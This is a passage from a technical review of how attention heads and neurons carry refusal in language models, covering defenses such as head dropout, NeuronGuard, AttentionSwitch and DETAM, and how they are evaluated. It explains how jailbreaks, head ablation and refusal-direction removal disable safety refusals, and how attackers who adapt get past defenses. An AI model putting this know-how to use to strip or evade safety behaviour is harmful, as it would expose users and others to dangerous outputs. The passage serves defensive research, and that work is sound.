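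They then found that the eight highest-scoring heads had a consistently lower combined score on jailbreak prompts than on the original request, and that different attacks weakened different heads. In Llama-2, one attack almost eliminated the contribution of a head in layer 12 but raised the score of another in layer 16. The comparison covers only one request. Heads chosen for their high scores on one prompt will tend to score lower on almost any other, so part of the drop may come from the selection. Adding harmless text of the same length would have been a useful control. Since Yin and colleagues found that safety heads in the middle layers stay active during successful attacks, the lower scores probably mean that the signal is weaker rather than absent.

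### Attention Head-level Dropout

Dropout is a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network so that it does not rely too much on any one of them. Huang and colleagues apply it to whole attention heads and call this Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD).

At each training step on harmful requests, AHD draws a random 0 or 1 for every head in every layer. A 0 removes the head's entire output, at all tokens and for all prompts in the batch. AHD then scales up the remaining heads to keep the layer's expected output the same:

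$$\tilde{o}_h = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\, o_h, \qquad m_h \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-\beta)$$

Here β is the dropout rate. The researchers used 0.5, so about half the heads are off at each training step and the rest have their outputs doubled. After training, all the heads work normally.

The training data consist of 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary ones from Alpaca, each paired with the model's own response. The training therefore teaches the model little about what to refuse. It mainly teaches the model to give the refusals it would already have given, but with half its heads missing. The combined loss is

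$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_H}\!\left[-\log \pi_{\beta_1}(y \mid x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\!\left[-\log \pi_{\beta_2}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where *D*_H and *D*_B are the harmful and benign data, and π_β is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* with dropout at rate β. The researchers set β₁ to 0.5 and β₂ to 0, so dropout applies only to the harmful data. They set α to 0.2, which gives the benign term four times the weight of the harmful one. Lower dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ordinary ability.

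### Why masking favors redundancy

Suppose a model has eight heads and refuses when their combined contribution to the refusal direction is at least 3. In one version, a single head contributes 8 and the others contribute nothing. In another, each head contributes 1. Without dropout, the total is 8 in both versions, so both refuse.

With a dropout rate of 0.5, the first version fails to refuse whenever its one useful head is off, which is half the time. In the second version each remaining head contributes 2, so the model fails only if fewer than two heads remain:

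$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1 + 8}{2^8} = \frac{9}{256} \approx 3.5\%$$

The first version has a much higher training loss, and the model can lower it by giving the idle heads a role in refusal. More generally, if head *h* contributes *c*ₕ, the variance of the total under dropout is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \sum_h c_h^2$$

The variance is 64 for the first version and 8 for the second. For a fixed total, it is smallest when all the heads contribute equally. The model fails to refuse when the total is low, and an unusually high total helps little, so training favors the even split.

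But dropout favors any arrangement that works with heads missing, including one that relies less on heads. AHD never switches off the feed-forward networks, so training could shift part of the refusal mechanism into them.

### Before and after training

Huang and colleagues repeated their ablation test on the trained models. They computed a new refusal direction for each model because the old one might have missed heads that had taken on a new role. The share of harmful answers rose much more gradually than in the earlier test as they removed heads, which would be expected if refusal had spread. But a stronger refusal signal or a greater role for the feed-forward networks could produce the same curve.

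They also tested four jailbreaks: two versions of AutoDAN, the GCG variant SI-GCG, and Adaptive, a random search guided by the model's token probabilities. The table shows the attack success rate before and after training.

| | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
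| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen-2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

These reductions are very large, and over-refusal stayed about the same, so the models were not simply refusing everything. However, the experiment did not include a copy of each model trained on the same data without dropout. Extra training on refusals might have stopped many of the attacks by itself.

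Huang and colleagues' gains could well come from fine-tuning itself rather than from dropout on attention heads. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a DeepSeek model on 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, without head dropout. The model's attack rejection rate rose from 61.7% to 99.5%, and it still responded properly to 90.4% of ordinary requests, although its score on a general knowledge test fell sharply. Huang and colleagues' models kept their general abilities much better, which could be due to dropout or to the large weight on benign data. Their training procedure was not tested without head dropout, so the evidence is strong that the whole procedure works but weak that spreading refusal is the reason.

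### Removing the most important parts during training

Random dropout rarely removes the most important heads together. At a rate of 0.5, the chance of dropping eight particular heads in the same step is about 0.4%, and for 50 particular heads it is less than one in a quadrillion. AHD therefore almost never trains a model under the conditions of the ablation test.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, train for that situation directly, though with neurons instead of heads. They fit a linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful from benign prompts, and select the neurons with the largest positive weights. They then run the model on harmful requests both normally and with those neurons set to zero, and minimize

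$$L_{\text{safe}} = \text{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p) + \text{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{abl}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{abl}} \,\|\, p)$$

The first two terms train the model to give a stock refusal, *y*_ref, in each run. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives that refusal a high probability. The third term keeps the ablated model's predictions, *p*_abl, close to its normal ones, *p*. Since the second term cannot train the neurons that are switched off, it trains others to support refusal. The researchers refit the classifiers at regular intervals, so neurons that take on this role become targets for ablation in turn.

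NeuronGuard reduced attack success to near zero across three models and six attacks, including attacks that switch off safety neurons inside the model and need no special prompt. One weakness, which it shares with the probe-based alarms, is that a neuron may help a classifier recognize harm without causing refusal. If so, ablating that neuron during training would put less pressure on the model to develop a substitute.

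### Choosing where to train

Changing more of a model for safety creates more chances to damage its other abilities. Gao and colleagues measured this while fine-tuning a Llama model to classify sentences by sentiment. In a large share of training steps, the inner product of the task gradient and the safety gradient was negative, so a small step that improved one objective would tend to harm the other.

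Their remedy is to pick one of the gradients at random and remove the part that opposes the other:

$$\hat{g}_1 = g_1 - \frac{\langle g_1, g_2 \rangle}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

If *g*₁ is (1, 2) and *g*₂ is (1, −1), their inner product is −1. The correction changes *g*₁ to (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to *g*₂ and so no longer conflicts with it. Because the choice of which gradient to correct is random, the same objective's gradient isn't always the one changed.

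Cai and colleagues introduced CAST in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026). As Obidov and colleagues describe it, CAST identifies the attention heads where safety updates conflict with preserving language ability, and restricts safety fine-tuning to heads with less conflict.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over the model's parameters, so one can divide it among the heads:

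$$\langle g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle = \sum_h \langle g_{\text{user},h}, g_{\text{safe},h} \rangle + \text{the other parameters}$$

Suppose three heads contribute −6, 1 and 2. Training all three gives a total of −3, which is a conflict, but leaving out the first gives +3. A conflict that appears to affect the whole model may come from a small part of it, and a developer who avoids that part can keep training the rest. But a list of low-conflict heads could go out of date. Gao and colleagues refit their classifiers because a set of safety neurons chosen at the start quickly becomes outdated.

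*NeST* (2026) restricts safety training even further. It identifies the neurons important for safety, groups those that behave similarly, and updates only these neurons, with one shared change for each group. NeuronGuard does almost the reverse, switching off such neurons so that others learn to perform the same function.

### How many heads to use

Obidov and colleagues provide some evidence on how many heads a defense should adjust. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and learns which heads to strengthen or weaken. Each selected head's output is multiplied by a positive number that depends on its query vector *q*:

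$$\alpha_h = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q} \cdot w_h}{\sqrt{d_h}} + b_h\right)\right]$$

Here *q̃* is the query scaled to a standard size, *d*ₕ is its number of entries, *g* is a nonlinear function and λ controls the strength of the change. The method learns *w*ₕ, *b*ₕ and a score for each head, and the score determines whether the head is selected. Most other methods choose the heads first and then decide how to change them. The researchers argue that the two choices should be made together because the best heads to change depend on the change itself.

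With 120 training examples, AttentionSwitch raised the attack rejection rate from 43.2% to 97.4% on OpenChat-3.5 and from 77.8% to 100% on Vicuna. The test used 2,115 new harmful prompts of nine types, six of which did not appear in the training data. Rejection was highest when the method adjusted about 20% to 30% of the heads, or roughly 200 to 300 in a model with 1,024. It was lower and less consistent when the method adjusted more heads.

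This suggests that a handful of heads is too few and that using all of them can be counterproductive. But the best number may depend on the amount of data. Each extra head adds parameters, so with at most 120 examples, adjusting more heads makes overfitting more likely. The result is also about how many heads to adjust, which may differ from how many heads refusal should depend on.

### Whether the two approaches conflict

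AHD and CAST conflict less than they seem to. AHD is meant to make refusal depend on many heads by the end of training, while CAST limits which heads the training can change. The output of a head that CAST leaves unchanged still depends on earlier layers, so the head may contribute more to refusal if those layers pass on a clearer sign of harm. CAST could therefore spread refusal beyond the heads it trains.

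The two methods would conflict if spreading refusal required changing the heads that CAST avoids. AHD applies dropout in every layer and had little effect on general ability, so training across all layers need not be very damaging. But the benign data may have prevented harm that safety training alone would have caused. A direct test would train two copies of a model with dropout on all heads, but update only the low-conflict heads in one copy. If that copy resisted ablation and jailbreaks as well as the other, a developer could get the benefits of both methods.

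### Resisting removal and resisting prompts

A model that keeps refusing when it loses heads may still fail against a jailbreak. Ablation removes chosen heads and leaves the others intact, whereas a prompt can affect many heads at once. The eight-head model, which refuses at a total of 3 or more, shows the difference:

| | No attack | Strongest head removed | Every head weakened by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
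| One head contributes 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight heads contribute 1 each | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| One head contributes 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Spreading refusal across more heads protects the model against the loss of one head but not against an attack that weakens all the heads equally. Doubling the strength of a single refusal head helps against uniform weakening but not against the loss of that head. Spreading therefore helps against adversarial prompts only to the extent that they weaken some heads more than others. Huang and colleagues found that different attacks weaken different heads, which is encouraging, but a suffix that draws attention away from the request could weaken many heads together.

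There is also evidence that a model can become more resistant to prompts without spreading refusal. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* reports that scaling the heads that detect harm and those that produce refusals raised Llama-3's share of safe responses from 77% to 99% under the GCG attack and from 15% to 99% under ADV-LLM. However, Gao and colleagues argue that earlier methods that train models to withstand harmful prompts offer little protection against someone who switches off neurons directly.

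Resistance to head removal matters mainly when an attacker has the weights, and that attacker does not need to find individual heads. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction from the whole model. In the toy model, this would eliminate the contributions of all eight heads at once, however evenly training had spread them. Huang and colleagues could still compute a refusal direction for each model trained with AHD, but they tested removing heads, not removing the direction.

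## Whether refusal depends on a few heads

Most of these proposals assume that a few heads account for much of a model's refusal, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zhou and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals by altering a single head, but a 2026 study altered every head of another model, one at a time, and the model never stopped refusing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers altered the heads.

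### Ships and Sahara

The Ships score, from 2024, measures how far a model's predictions for a harmful query *q* move when the researcher ablates head *h*:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

Here θ∖*h* is the model without the head, and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and the ablation lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.2. The score is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. An ablation that raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would also give a positive score, about 0.14. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model already refuses nearly all harmful queries, so a large shift is almost certainly toward answering.

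Their best-known result, the rise in the share of harmful answers from 4% to 64%, comes from ablating the highest-scoring head for each query. The same test on Vicuna-7B raised the share from 27% to 55%. That head can differ between queries, so these results do not show that refusal depends on one particular head.

A second version of the score addresses this by covering a whole set of queries *Q*. Zhou and colleagues collected the top layer's activations for all the queries, extracted the directions along which they vary most, and measured how far an ablation rotates those directions:

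$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1} \sigma_r$$

Each σᵣ is the cosine of one of the angles between the original directions and the new ones, so an ablation that changes none of the directions scores zero. Sahara uses this score to build a group of heads. It starts with an empty group, tries adding each head in the model, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats. The groups typically had no more than five heads.

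The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat rose when the researchers ablated these groups. The first figure is for the MaliciousInstruct queries and the second for JailbreakBench.

| Heads ablated | Attention made uniform | Output scaled to almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63, +58 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | +68, +65 | +2, 0 |
| 3 | +72, +68 | +2, −1 |
| 5 | +66, +63 | +3, 0 |

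Ablating one fixed head therefore produces most of the effect, at least when the ablation makes that head's attention uniform. Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of the model's 1,024 heads separately and found that only a few mattered. These tests used a plain question-and-answer format. With the developer's chat format and system prompt, which are closer to ordinary use, the effect was smaller but still large. The model answered none of the harmful queries before the ablation and more than 30% afterward.

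The ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat overlapped substantially with those in Vicuna, another fine-tune of the same base model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7b-chat's attention parameters with those of its base model, which had no safety training, the chat model remained almost as safe. The heads seem to acquire their role in pretraining, and safety training presumably teaches the rest of the model to use their output. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with the opposite experiment, copying weights from safety-trained models into their unaligned counterparts. In both pairs of models, copying the feed-forward networks transferred much more refusal than copying the attention layers.

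### A search that found no refusal circuit

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for a small part of the network that refusal requires. Kwon zeroed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers of 12 heads) one at a time, and the refusal rate never fell. The ablations did have an effect, since they changed the model's next-token scores. Zeroing all the attention in a middle layer changed those scores about five times as much, and refusal still stayed at 100%.

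Zeroing the first attention layer eliminated refusals, but the model then wrote strings of unrelated words. With all attention removed, it gave the same gibberish to every prompt, harmful or harmless. A program that searches for refusal phrases would have counted this output as a complete loss of safety. Kwon therefore set a stricter test, in which an ablation had to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without doing comparable damage to answers to harmless prompts, and no head or layer passed.

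Kwon repeated the search on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training, but tested only whole attention layers, using 16 requests that the model refused. Only the first of its 40 layers had much effect. Removing it lowered refusals from 16 to 11 and made the text less coherent. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports a related test on three models. Zeroing up to 20 heads, ranked by their attention to the system prompt, changed at most one refusal in each model.

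Kwon's search is good evidence that no single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B is necessary for refusal. It is weaker evidence that a small group isn't, because counting refusals can hide large changes in how close the model is to complying. Suppose that the model's score for refusing is 7, its score for complying is 2, and three heads contribute 2 each to the refusal score. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

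| Heads removed | Score for refusing | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.27 |

A model that always picks the likelier reply would still refuse after losing any one or two of these heads, but would comply after losing all three. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about this problem in general and recommends measuring log-probabilities instead. Kwon did not test groups of heads across layers. Testing every group is impractical because 336 heads form 56,280 pairs and more than six million groups of three, so any search needs a good way to rank the heads first.

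### Small circuits spread over many heads

Two other studies from 2026 found that refusal relies on a small part of the network, though they selected connections or parameters instead of whole heads. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranks 260,956 connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Ablating the top 3,000, about 1% of the total, lowered the refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. When only those connections kept their normal values, the model refused 95.3% of the prompts. Ablating random sets of connections barely changed the model's preference for refusing.

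*SafeEvo* (2026) extracts circuits with less than 1% of the parameters from models that have had only pretraining. The full models refused 15% to 48% of a new set of harmful queries, while the circuits alone refused all of them. Removing the circuit is a more informative test, because a circuit that refused every prompt, harmful or not, would also reach 100%. Without the circuit, the models refused none of the queries. The same kind of ablation left safety-trained models refusing less than 1%.

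These results suggest that refusal is not spread evenly through the model. But 3,000 connections can involve most of a model's heads, and 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters, about as many as 33 complete heads of Llama-2-7B contain. A method that protects or strengthens heads could miss much of such a circuit and also affect many parameters outside it.

### Removing a head and reversing it

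Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for a head's normal output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several, including replacing the output with zeros (zero ablation), with the average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or with the output from another prompt chosen at random (resample ablation). Counterfactual ablation uses the output from a prompt chosen for contrast, such as a harmless version of a harmful prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least damages the model's performance.

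*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains why zero ablation and mean ablation can give different answers. A head's output on a given prompt is its average output plus a deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head adds the same amount to the refusal direction on every prompt, zero ablation weakens refusal and mean ablation leaves refusal unchanged. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model needs the head's entire output, including the part that carries no information about the particular request.

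Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on one scale. For a prompt and its counterpart of the opposite kind, let *m* be the midpoint between a component's two activations, and Δ its activation on the counterpart minus its activation on the prompt. Setting the activation to *v* is then a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the component the activation it would have on the other prompt. The toy head from earlier contributes 2.82 to refusal on a harmful prompt. If it contributes 0.80 on a matching harmless one, the interventions compare as follows on this scale.

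| Intervention | Contribution to refusal | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | +1 |
| Use the average of the two outputs | 1.81 | 0 |
| Make attention uniform | 1.67 | −0.1 |
| Copy the output from the harmless prompt | 0.80 | −1 |
| Set the output to zero | 0 | −1.8 |
| Reverse the output | −2.82 | −4.6 |

Zeroing does not correspond to a fixed dose, so a study that zeroes two heads can intervene much more strongly on one than on the other. A head that contributed 1 on the harmful prompt and −1 on the harmless one would be at dose 0 when zeroed. Reversing a head's output is a stronger intervention than zeroing it. Yin and colleagues disabled refusal by pushing 8 heads against it, so their result is compatible with Kwon's finding that zeroing a head has no effect.

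Uniform attention is a mild intervention in the toy example, yet in Llama-2-7b-chat it was far more effective than scaling a head's output to almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads matter because they pick out the harmful content, and that redundancy in the model masks the loss of their output. But a head with uniform attention still writes to the residual stream, and its output may be unusual. Heads often attend to the first token when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them, and this attention probably adds little to their output. Spreading it over the whole prompt could produce a large output of a kind that later layers rarely receive.

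If that is right, the single-head result shows that one malfunctioning head can disrupt refusal, not that refusal depends on that head. The column for scaled outputs is the fairer comparison with Kwon's experiment, and the results match: removing the output of one to five fixed heads had almost no effect. When heads were chosen separately for each query, scaling down one raised the attack success rate by only 3 to 7 points, but scaling down three raised it by 32 to 41. Huang and colleagues' ablation curves, where disrupting refusal took 20 to 50 heads, also suggest that refusal depends on groups of heads that vary with the prompt.

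### Backups and counterweights

When a head is removed, other components may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens of its training text. For many heads in the later layers, removing the head changed the model's output less than the change in the head's direct effect on the next token implied, so something else had made up part of the loss. They found self-repair in models of different sizes and families, but it was rarely complete.

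Some of these backups contribute very little in normal operation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The head's contribution to the correct name rises from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the heads that normally supply the name are removed. A test that ablates heads one at a time would rank it as unimportant.

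Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing has to switch on for this to happen. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, and measured how much each later component supported it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the support followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

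Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 are counterweights, which always partly oppose the main neurons. For example, a counterweight whose own value is 0.5 and whose slope is −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 once the main signal is gone, which offsets 1.5 of the loss.

None of these experiments involved refusal. Self-repair could explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B kept refusing after losing any single head, but so could a large margin in favor of refusing, as in the example with three heads.

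### Rankings, judges and models

Two studies that each ablate "the top ten heads" may be ablating almost entirely different heads. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues found little overlap between the ten heads that scored highest with uniform attention and the ten that scored highest with scaled outputs. Where values are set to zero also matters. On a copying task, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares zeroing a head before the output matrix with zeroing the corresponding entries after it. The second method is an easy mistake to make, and it does not isolate a head because the matrix has already mixed all the heads together. The two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.06, and their top five heads did not overlap.

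Rerunning the same method can also suggest different conclusions. *ASGuard* (2025) applies Sahara with its default settings and finds important heads scattered across early and late layers, with no single center. But it counts every head that scores above zero as important, which is a low threshold for a score calculated from angles, so many of these heads may matter little.

Studies also differ in how they score garbled text. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, but treated repetitive or very short output as harmless. Their attack success rate peaked at three ablated heads and then fell because larger ablations produced more of this nonsense. Their rule would still count a coherent but irrelevant answer as harmful. Kwon read the output, which is more reliable but harder to do at scale.

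*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests three candidate refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Removing one of them stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Removing another turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the third turned none. In contrast, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction sharply reduced refusals in older models. Refusal may therefore be harder to disable through any single part in newer or differently trained models.

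The models that Kwon and Zhou et al. studied differ in size, developer and training, and no one has run both searches on the same model. The fact that their results disagree is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

### Heads that suppress refusal

In some reasoning models, a few heads seem to prevent refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it will refuse, and applied it at every token of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, including versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models showed little or no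 drop.

The collapse happens at a fixed marker that ends the reasoning. The marker is the same for harmless prompts, which show no such drop, so the model must be bringing in information from earlier text, and attention heads are what carry it. To find the heads responsible, the researchers passed each head's output through the probe by itself:

$$s_h = w \cdot o_h + b$$

A small share of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Zeroing the outputs of about 3% of heads (about 31 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, the rate for two of the models was between 19% and 38%.

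The safety model that judged the answers looks for harmful content, so it would probably count garbled text as safe. The researchers rescaled the remaining output to keep the text coherent. They removed 10% of heads only when measuring the probe's score, because removing that many can make generation collapse. They also say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve and that the same heads may serve other purposes. They preferred to fine-tune the models on 700 examples with especially steep cliffs, which reduced attack success to 3% to 6%.

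This is fairly strong evidence that the failure is localized, but it doesn't show that refusal itself is. The refusal signal was already present during the reasoning, and the heads only kept it from reaching the answer. A defense that strengthened every head with a large effect on refusal, without checking whether each one promotes or suppresses it, would make such a model less safe.

### What the answer means for the defenses

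Refusal in the models studied so far probably depends on tens of heads, which vary somewhat from prompt to prompt, and also depends heavily on feed-forward networks. A single malfunctioning head can disrupt refusal, but refusal rarely requires any particular head.

Monitoring is the defense least affected by whether refusal depends on a few heads, because an alarm only needs heads that carry information about harm. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that feed-forward networks write toward the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. Heads are therefore a sensible place to look for a signal, even if the model could refuse without them. If refusal did depend on a few heads, a jailbreak could disturb those and leave the others intact, so the alarm should read the others.

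Strengthening a few heads may not be enough for a defense that restores attention. DETAM worked fairly well even with randomly chosen heads, which is consistent with many heads being able to contribute to refusal. If refusal is spread widely, a defender may have to change more heads or change each one more strongly, with a greater risk of damaging the text. Counterweights could add to the difficulty by opposing the main signal as it recovers.

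Shielding, which freezes safety-critical heads, depends most on the view that refusal relies on a few heads. Experiments that swapped weights between models suggest that safety training acts mostly through the feed-forward networks, so freezing heads may protect the part of the model that least needs it. Methods that constrain all heads or select individual weights are less exposed to this problem.

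### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could resolve much of the dispute by running the competing tests on the same models, including Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each model's official chat format. They would use half of the prompts to rank the heads by Ships, by projection onto the refusal direction, and by probe accuracy. On the other half, they would ablate increasingly large groups of heads. For each group, they would compare four ablation methods, which are zeroing, uniform attention, substituting outputs from matched harmless prompts, and reversing outputs.

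Each result would need a comparison with random heads from the same layers whose outputs are of similar size. The copying study shows that this is practical, as it compares its top five heads with 1,000 random draws. Its ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data. The researchers should record both the log-probability of refusing and the share of coherent harmful answers, and check that harmless answers remain good. After removing the most important group, they should rank the remaining heads again to find any backups.

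Refusal would be localized if copying harmless outputs into the same few heads produced coherent harmful answers on most prompts, far more often than copying them into random heads, and if the second ranking revealed no strong backups. If harmful answers appeared only after tens of heads were removed, or if the best group changed with every prompt, there would be little reason to shield a short list of heads. If uniform attention or reversal produced harmful answers but copied outputs did not, the heads would be places where refusal is easy to disrupt, and a defender would do better to check them for abnormal outputs than to preserve their weights.

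## Whether the defenses hold against attackers who adapt

Most results so far come from attacks designed without the defense in mind. An attacker who knows how a defense works, or who keeps trying, can look for prompts that get past it.

### What stored prompts measure

Researchers usually test a defense by collecting jailbreaks that work on an undefended model and counting how many still work once the defense is on. Many of those jailbreaks may have worked only by a small margin. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is at least 3, and an automated search stops as soon as it finds a prompt that brings the score below 3. If all the collected prompts have scores between 2.8 and 3, a defense that adds 0.2 to every score will block them all. The attack success rate falls from 100% to zero, but an attacker who ran the search slightly longer would get through again. A defense that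 adds 10 to every score would get the same result on these prompts, so the test can't distinguish it from the one that adds 0.2.

An attacker can pick whichever existing attack works best, so an average over several attacks can be misleading. Li and colleagues tested DETAM, which raises attention to the user's core request, and several competing defenses on Vicuna-13B, applying five attacks to the same 100 requests. One competitor, Goal Priority, adds safety instructions to the prompt.

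| Defense | Average attack success | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 90% |
| Goal Priority | 31.4% | 73% |
| BackTranslation | 22.0% | 57% |
| SafeDecoding | 11.8% | 31% |
| DETAM | 4.0% | 7% |

DETAM is still clearly ahead. An attacker who tried all five attacks on every request would succeed on between 7 and 20 of the 100 requests, depending on how much the successes overlap. But these figures cover only attacks that already existed, and DETAM let through 26.5% of the more varied WildJailbreak prompts on the same model.

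Tests of detectors are also weak because many of the stored prompts do not work on the model being tested. Yin and colleagues describe their detector as robust to adversarial prompts, and their main tests use ten fixed datasets. On SALAD-Bench, Llama-3-8B's own refusals score 0.887, so the model must have refused most of those attacks. The result for Gemma-2B is more informative, because the detector did far better on the same dataset than that model's own refusals. But the people who wrote the prompts were trying to get an answer from a model and had no reason to evade a detector.

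### The strongest attacker in each test

The table sorts the defenses by the strongest attacker in their main tests. "Known jailbreaks" means standard attacks or public collections of prompts.

| Defense | What the attacker could do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' detector | Use known jailbreaks | Ten fixed datasets |
| AISA | Use known jailbreaks | 13 fixed datasets, with nine kinds of automated jailbreak |
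| Zheng and colleagues' image-model detector | Use known jailbreaks | Fixed sets of harmful images and text |
| Kadali and Papalexakis's layer skipping | Use known jailbreaks | 100 jailbreak prompts |
| DETAM | Use known jailbreaks | Five attacks and 200 WildJailbreak prompts |
| Arai and colleagues' head intervention | Use known jailbreaks | Several attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues' suppression | Use known jailbreaks | 1,500 GCG prompts |
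| TSSF | Use known jailbreaks | Eight attacks |
| WSR-Tune | Use known jailbreaks | Three kinds of jailbreak after harmless fine-tuning |
| Attention Sharpening | Adapt prompts to the defended model | GCG |
| AttentionSwitch | Adapt prompts to the defended model | GCG and PAIR |
| ASGuard | Adapt prompts to the defended model | GCG and PAIR, in a test by another group |
| Surgery | Choose fine-tuning data | Harmful examples mixed with harmless ones |
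| SafetyLock | Choose fine-tuning data | Up to 10,000 harmful examples |
| Attention Head-level Dropout | Edit the model | Removal of the top-ranked heads |
| NeuronGuard | Edit the model | Switching off safety neurons |

A defense that survives an attacker who can edit the model may still fail against one who can only write prompts, even though the first attacker has more power. Huang and colleagues ranked the heads again after training with dropout, so their ablation test targeted the defended model. One of their four jailbreaks is named Adaptive, but the name refers to a search method and does not by itself show that the search targeted the trained model. In SafetyLock's fine-tuning tests, the attacker finished training before the defense was applied, so could not adapt to it.

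Song and colleagues state their assumptions about the attacker most clearly. The attacker may optimize prompts on a private copy of another model, but sees only the target's answers and does not know what defenses it has. Under these assumptions, the paper tests whether AISA, which raises an alarm based on 16 attention heads, still works when the attacker has targeted a different model. It reads the heads of three models on jailbreaks made against Mistral-7B and on jailbreaks made against Llama-2-7B, and reports accuracy from 91% to 99%. The alarm's accuracy therefore depends little on which model the attacker targeted, though none of these attackers was trying to avoid the alarm.

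Their assumption is reasonable for an attacker who copies a prompt from an online forum, but much weaker for a persistent one, who can learn about an undisclosed defense by watching which prompts fail.

### AttentionSwitch and ASGuard

Obidov and colleagues made the main adaptive comparison of head-level defenses, running two attacks directly against models protected by their own method, AttentionSwitch, and by *ASGuard*.

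Both methods rescale the outputs of selected heads. AttentionSwitch uses one multiplier per head and recalculates it at every token of the prompt. In the tested version, the multiplier lies between 1/5 and 5, so the method can strengthen or weaken a head's output but not reverse its sign. The diverted toy head contributes 0.39 to refusal under attack, so the largest multiplier would raise its contribution to 1.95, still below the 2.82 it contributes without an attack.

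ASGuard finds heads that are active when one jailbreak succeeds and learns a fixed multiplier for each entry of their outputs. It fine-tunes the model on refusals with the multipliers in place and then removes them, so the finished model has new weights but no extra parts. The main test used a jailbreak that rewords the request, and ASGuard lowered its success rate from 42% to 8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the fine-tuning, the multipliers lowered the Llama rate to 13%, while zeroing the same heads lowered it only to 29%.

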